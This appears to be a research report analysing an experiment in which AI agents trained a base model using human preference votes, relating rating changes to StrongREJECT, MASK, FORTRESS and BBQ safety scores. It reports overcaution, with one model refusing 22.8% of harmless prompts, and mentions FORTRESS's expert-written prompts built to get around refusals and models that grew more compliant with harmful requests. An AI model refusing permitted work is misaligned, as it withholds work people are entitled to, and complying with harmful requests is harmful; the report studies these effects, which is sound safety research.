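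The agents used the votes differently. Four trained their models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and four trained theirs to imitate preferred answers. GPT-6 Astra wrote corrected answers, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash did not train on its battles. The table shows how each model changed from Stage 1 to Stage 2. Lower scores are safer on StrongREJECT and FORTRESS, and higher scores are better on MASK and BBQ.

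| Agent | Use of votes | Rating change | StrongREJECT | MASK | FORTRESS | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | imitation | +172 | 12.2 → 1.2 | 71.6 → 69.7 | 32.4 → 38.0 | 74.6 → 77.7 |
| Step 5 Preview | imitation | +98 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 70.9 → 69.7 | 17.9 → 17.2 | 71.4 → 72.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | none | +68 | 2.6 → 24.5 | 63.0 → 79.3 | 43.0 → 43.4 | 82.4 → 56.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | imitation | +60 | 31.4 → 24.3 | 60.3 → 64.4 | 36.2 → 40.6 | 86.8 → 86.3 |
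| Gemini 3.8 Flash | pairs | +45 | 43.6 → 36.2 | 68.8 → 67.7 | 53.2 → 51.4 | 77.1 → 77.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | pairs | +10 | 34.4 → 32.9 | 62.3 → 64.5 | 55.3 → 55.9 | 92.1 → 90.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | imitation | +9 | 1.2 → 1.7 | 67.1 → 72.5 | 34.8 → 29.3 | 93.2 → 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | rewritten answers | +6 | 1.2 → 0.6 | 64.3 → 68.0 | 57.3 → 49.2 | 93.3 → 92.9 |
| Kimi K3 | pairs | −13 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 67.7 → 72.6 | 18.9 → 15.0 | 91.9 → 91.6 |
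| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | pairs | −14 | 1.2 → 0.3 | 72.2 → 70.1 | 23.1 → 33.0 | 84.7 → 56.5 |

Of the nine agents that used their votes, six lowered their model's StrongREJECT score and none raised it by more than half a point. The only large increase came from the agent that did not train on votes.

### Ratings and safety scores

The next table gives Spearman correlations calculated from the published scores. A positive correlation means that models with higher ratings, or larger rating gains, tended to do better on the safety test.

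| Test | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Change between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.26 |
| MASK | −0.31 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
| FORTRESS | −0.55 | −0.48 | −0.27 |
| BBQ | +0.79 | +0.13 | +0.52 |

Only BBQ in Stage 1 passes the 0.65 threshold for ten models, and even that result is less secure because twelve tests were run. A correlation as strong as 0.79 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time in a single test, but about 7% of the time in at least one of twelve.

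Ratings did not predict a model's performance on StrongREJECT. In Stage 1, the three models with the most harmful answers, trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse, ranked seventh, second and eighth in the ratings. Voters had little chance to notice the difference because most of their questions asked for things like analysis, explanations, facts, advice or maths.

On FORTRESS, the higher-rated models tended to be riskier in both stages, and capability could explain this. *RSI Arena* measures how far each model moved from the base model's level to NVIDIA Instruct's on 12 capability tests. In Stage 1, this progress correlated at 0.72 with the rating and at about 0.75 with FORTRESS risk. Capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54 between rating and risk, almost exactly the observed 0.55. A more capable model can give more of the specific details that FORTRESS counts as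 harmful, so it gets a higher risk score when it complies.

Capability explains less of the BBQ result. The same calculation gives an expected correlation of about 0.48, compared with the observed 0.79. The partial correlation is about 0.60, which is fairly strong, but chance could still produce it in a sample of ten.

A model can also do well on one test of harmful answers and badly on the other. GPT-6 Astra's model, the highest rated in Stage 1, scored only 1.2 on StrongREJECT but had the highest FORTRESS risk of the ten models, at 57.3. It rarely helped with plainly harmful requests but was much less reliable when experts had written the prompts to get around its refusals.

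### DeepSeek's model gains the most

DeepSeek's model was the lowest rated in Stage 1, partly because its answers were short, with a median length of 61 tokens. After the agent studied the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens and the model gained 172 points relative to NVIDIA Instruct. Style control was already in use, so the gain isn't simply a reward for length, though longer answers can also be more complete.

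The agent trained its model to imitate the winning answers from its battles, with those answers repeated 60 times and mixed with other public data. It also wrote a system prompt telling the model never to refuse a harmless request. The model's StrongREJECT score fell from 12.2 to 1.2, meaning it complied less with harmful requests, though one might expect this setup to have the opposite effect.

In this experiment, a large rise in preference came with a large fall in one measure of harm, but FORTRESS risk rose by 5.6 points and honesty fell by 1.9. The agent changed the votes, other training data and system prompt together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them reduced harmful compliance.

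### MiniMax's model becomes more harmful

MiniMax's model gained 68 points, while its StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Training on votes does not explain the weaker refusals, because the agent trained its model on the model's own answers to public chat prompts and maths problems. The last round used only maths, and the greatest-common-divisor experiment by Lu and colleagues found that arithmetic training alone can weaken refusals. This is a plausible explanation, but *RSI Arena* did not test it.

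The same model's MASK score rose from 63.0 to 79.3, the largest improvement of any model. If both scores are right, it became both more honest and more willing to help with harmful requests, which one overall safety score would not have shown. But a higher MASK score doesn't necessarily mean a more honest model. The untrained base model scored 83.6 because it seldom answered coherently, and MASK doesn't count incoherent answers as lies.

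Its BBQ score fell from 82.4 to 56.9, probably mostly because of a formatting problem. In Stage 2, 1,877 of its 5,000 answers contained no choice that the scoring program could read. If the program marked all of these wrong, the model got about 91% of its readable answers right. Using that figure would raise the BBQ correlation to +0.36 in Stage 2 and +0.73 for the changes. The second correlation would pass the threshold for chance, but it depends heavily on the order of very small changes, because seven of the ten models moved by less than 1.5 points.

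### MiMo's model loses on both

MiMo's model lost 14 rating points, and its BBQ score fell from 84.7 to 56.5 because it more often named a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one. It answered only 44.9% of these ambiguous questions correctly.

If voters dislike being told that a question has no answer, training on their votes could teach a model to commit to one anyway. But the Grok, Kimi and Gemini models were also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and their BBQ scores changed by 1.2 points or less. MiMo's method included eleven rounds of preference training, pairs from other sources and a step that combined the weights of different versions, so another part of the method could be the cause.

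Voters may not have noticed the new bias. A 14-point loss means winning 48% of battles instead of 50%, and it is well within the margin of error. The model's StrongREJECT score improved slightly, from 1.2 to 0.3, but its FORTRESS risk rose by 9.9 points.

### One run per agent and few votes

The rating changes are uncertain because each combines four estimates, the ratings of the model and NVIDIA Instruct in both arenas. If their errors are independent, the 68-point gain for MiniMax's model has a margin of error of about ±130 points. Only the 172-point gain for DeepSeek's model clearly exceeds its margin of about ±142. Errors in NVIDIA Instruct's ratings shift all ten changes by the same amount, so they don't affect the correlations, but errors in the other ratings do.

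Each agent also ran only once, on one base model. Repeating a run with different random choices might have changed the safety scores by an unknown amount. The base model is also much smaller than the leading commercial models, with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time.

Low risk scores can come from undesirable behaviour. The untrained base model had a FORTRESS risk of 9.6 because it rarely gave coherent answers. Step's Stage 1 model had the lowest risk of the ten, 17.9, but refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA Instruct. Step's agent had included safety data in the model's training, which may have made it too cautious. A correlation between ratings and FORTRESS risk therefore partly reflects the difference between useful models and ones that refuse too much.

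The most important gap is that the experiment had no control group. In Stage 2, every agent got votes, extra time and extra computing power at once. MiniMax's model made the third-largest gain without training on its votes, so some of the other gains might also have happened without them. In a stronger experiment, each agent would train two copies of its Stage 1 model on the same budget, one with access to votes and one without, and repeat both runs several times. The difference between the copies would measure the votes' effect on ratings and safety.
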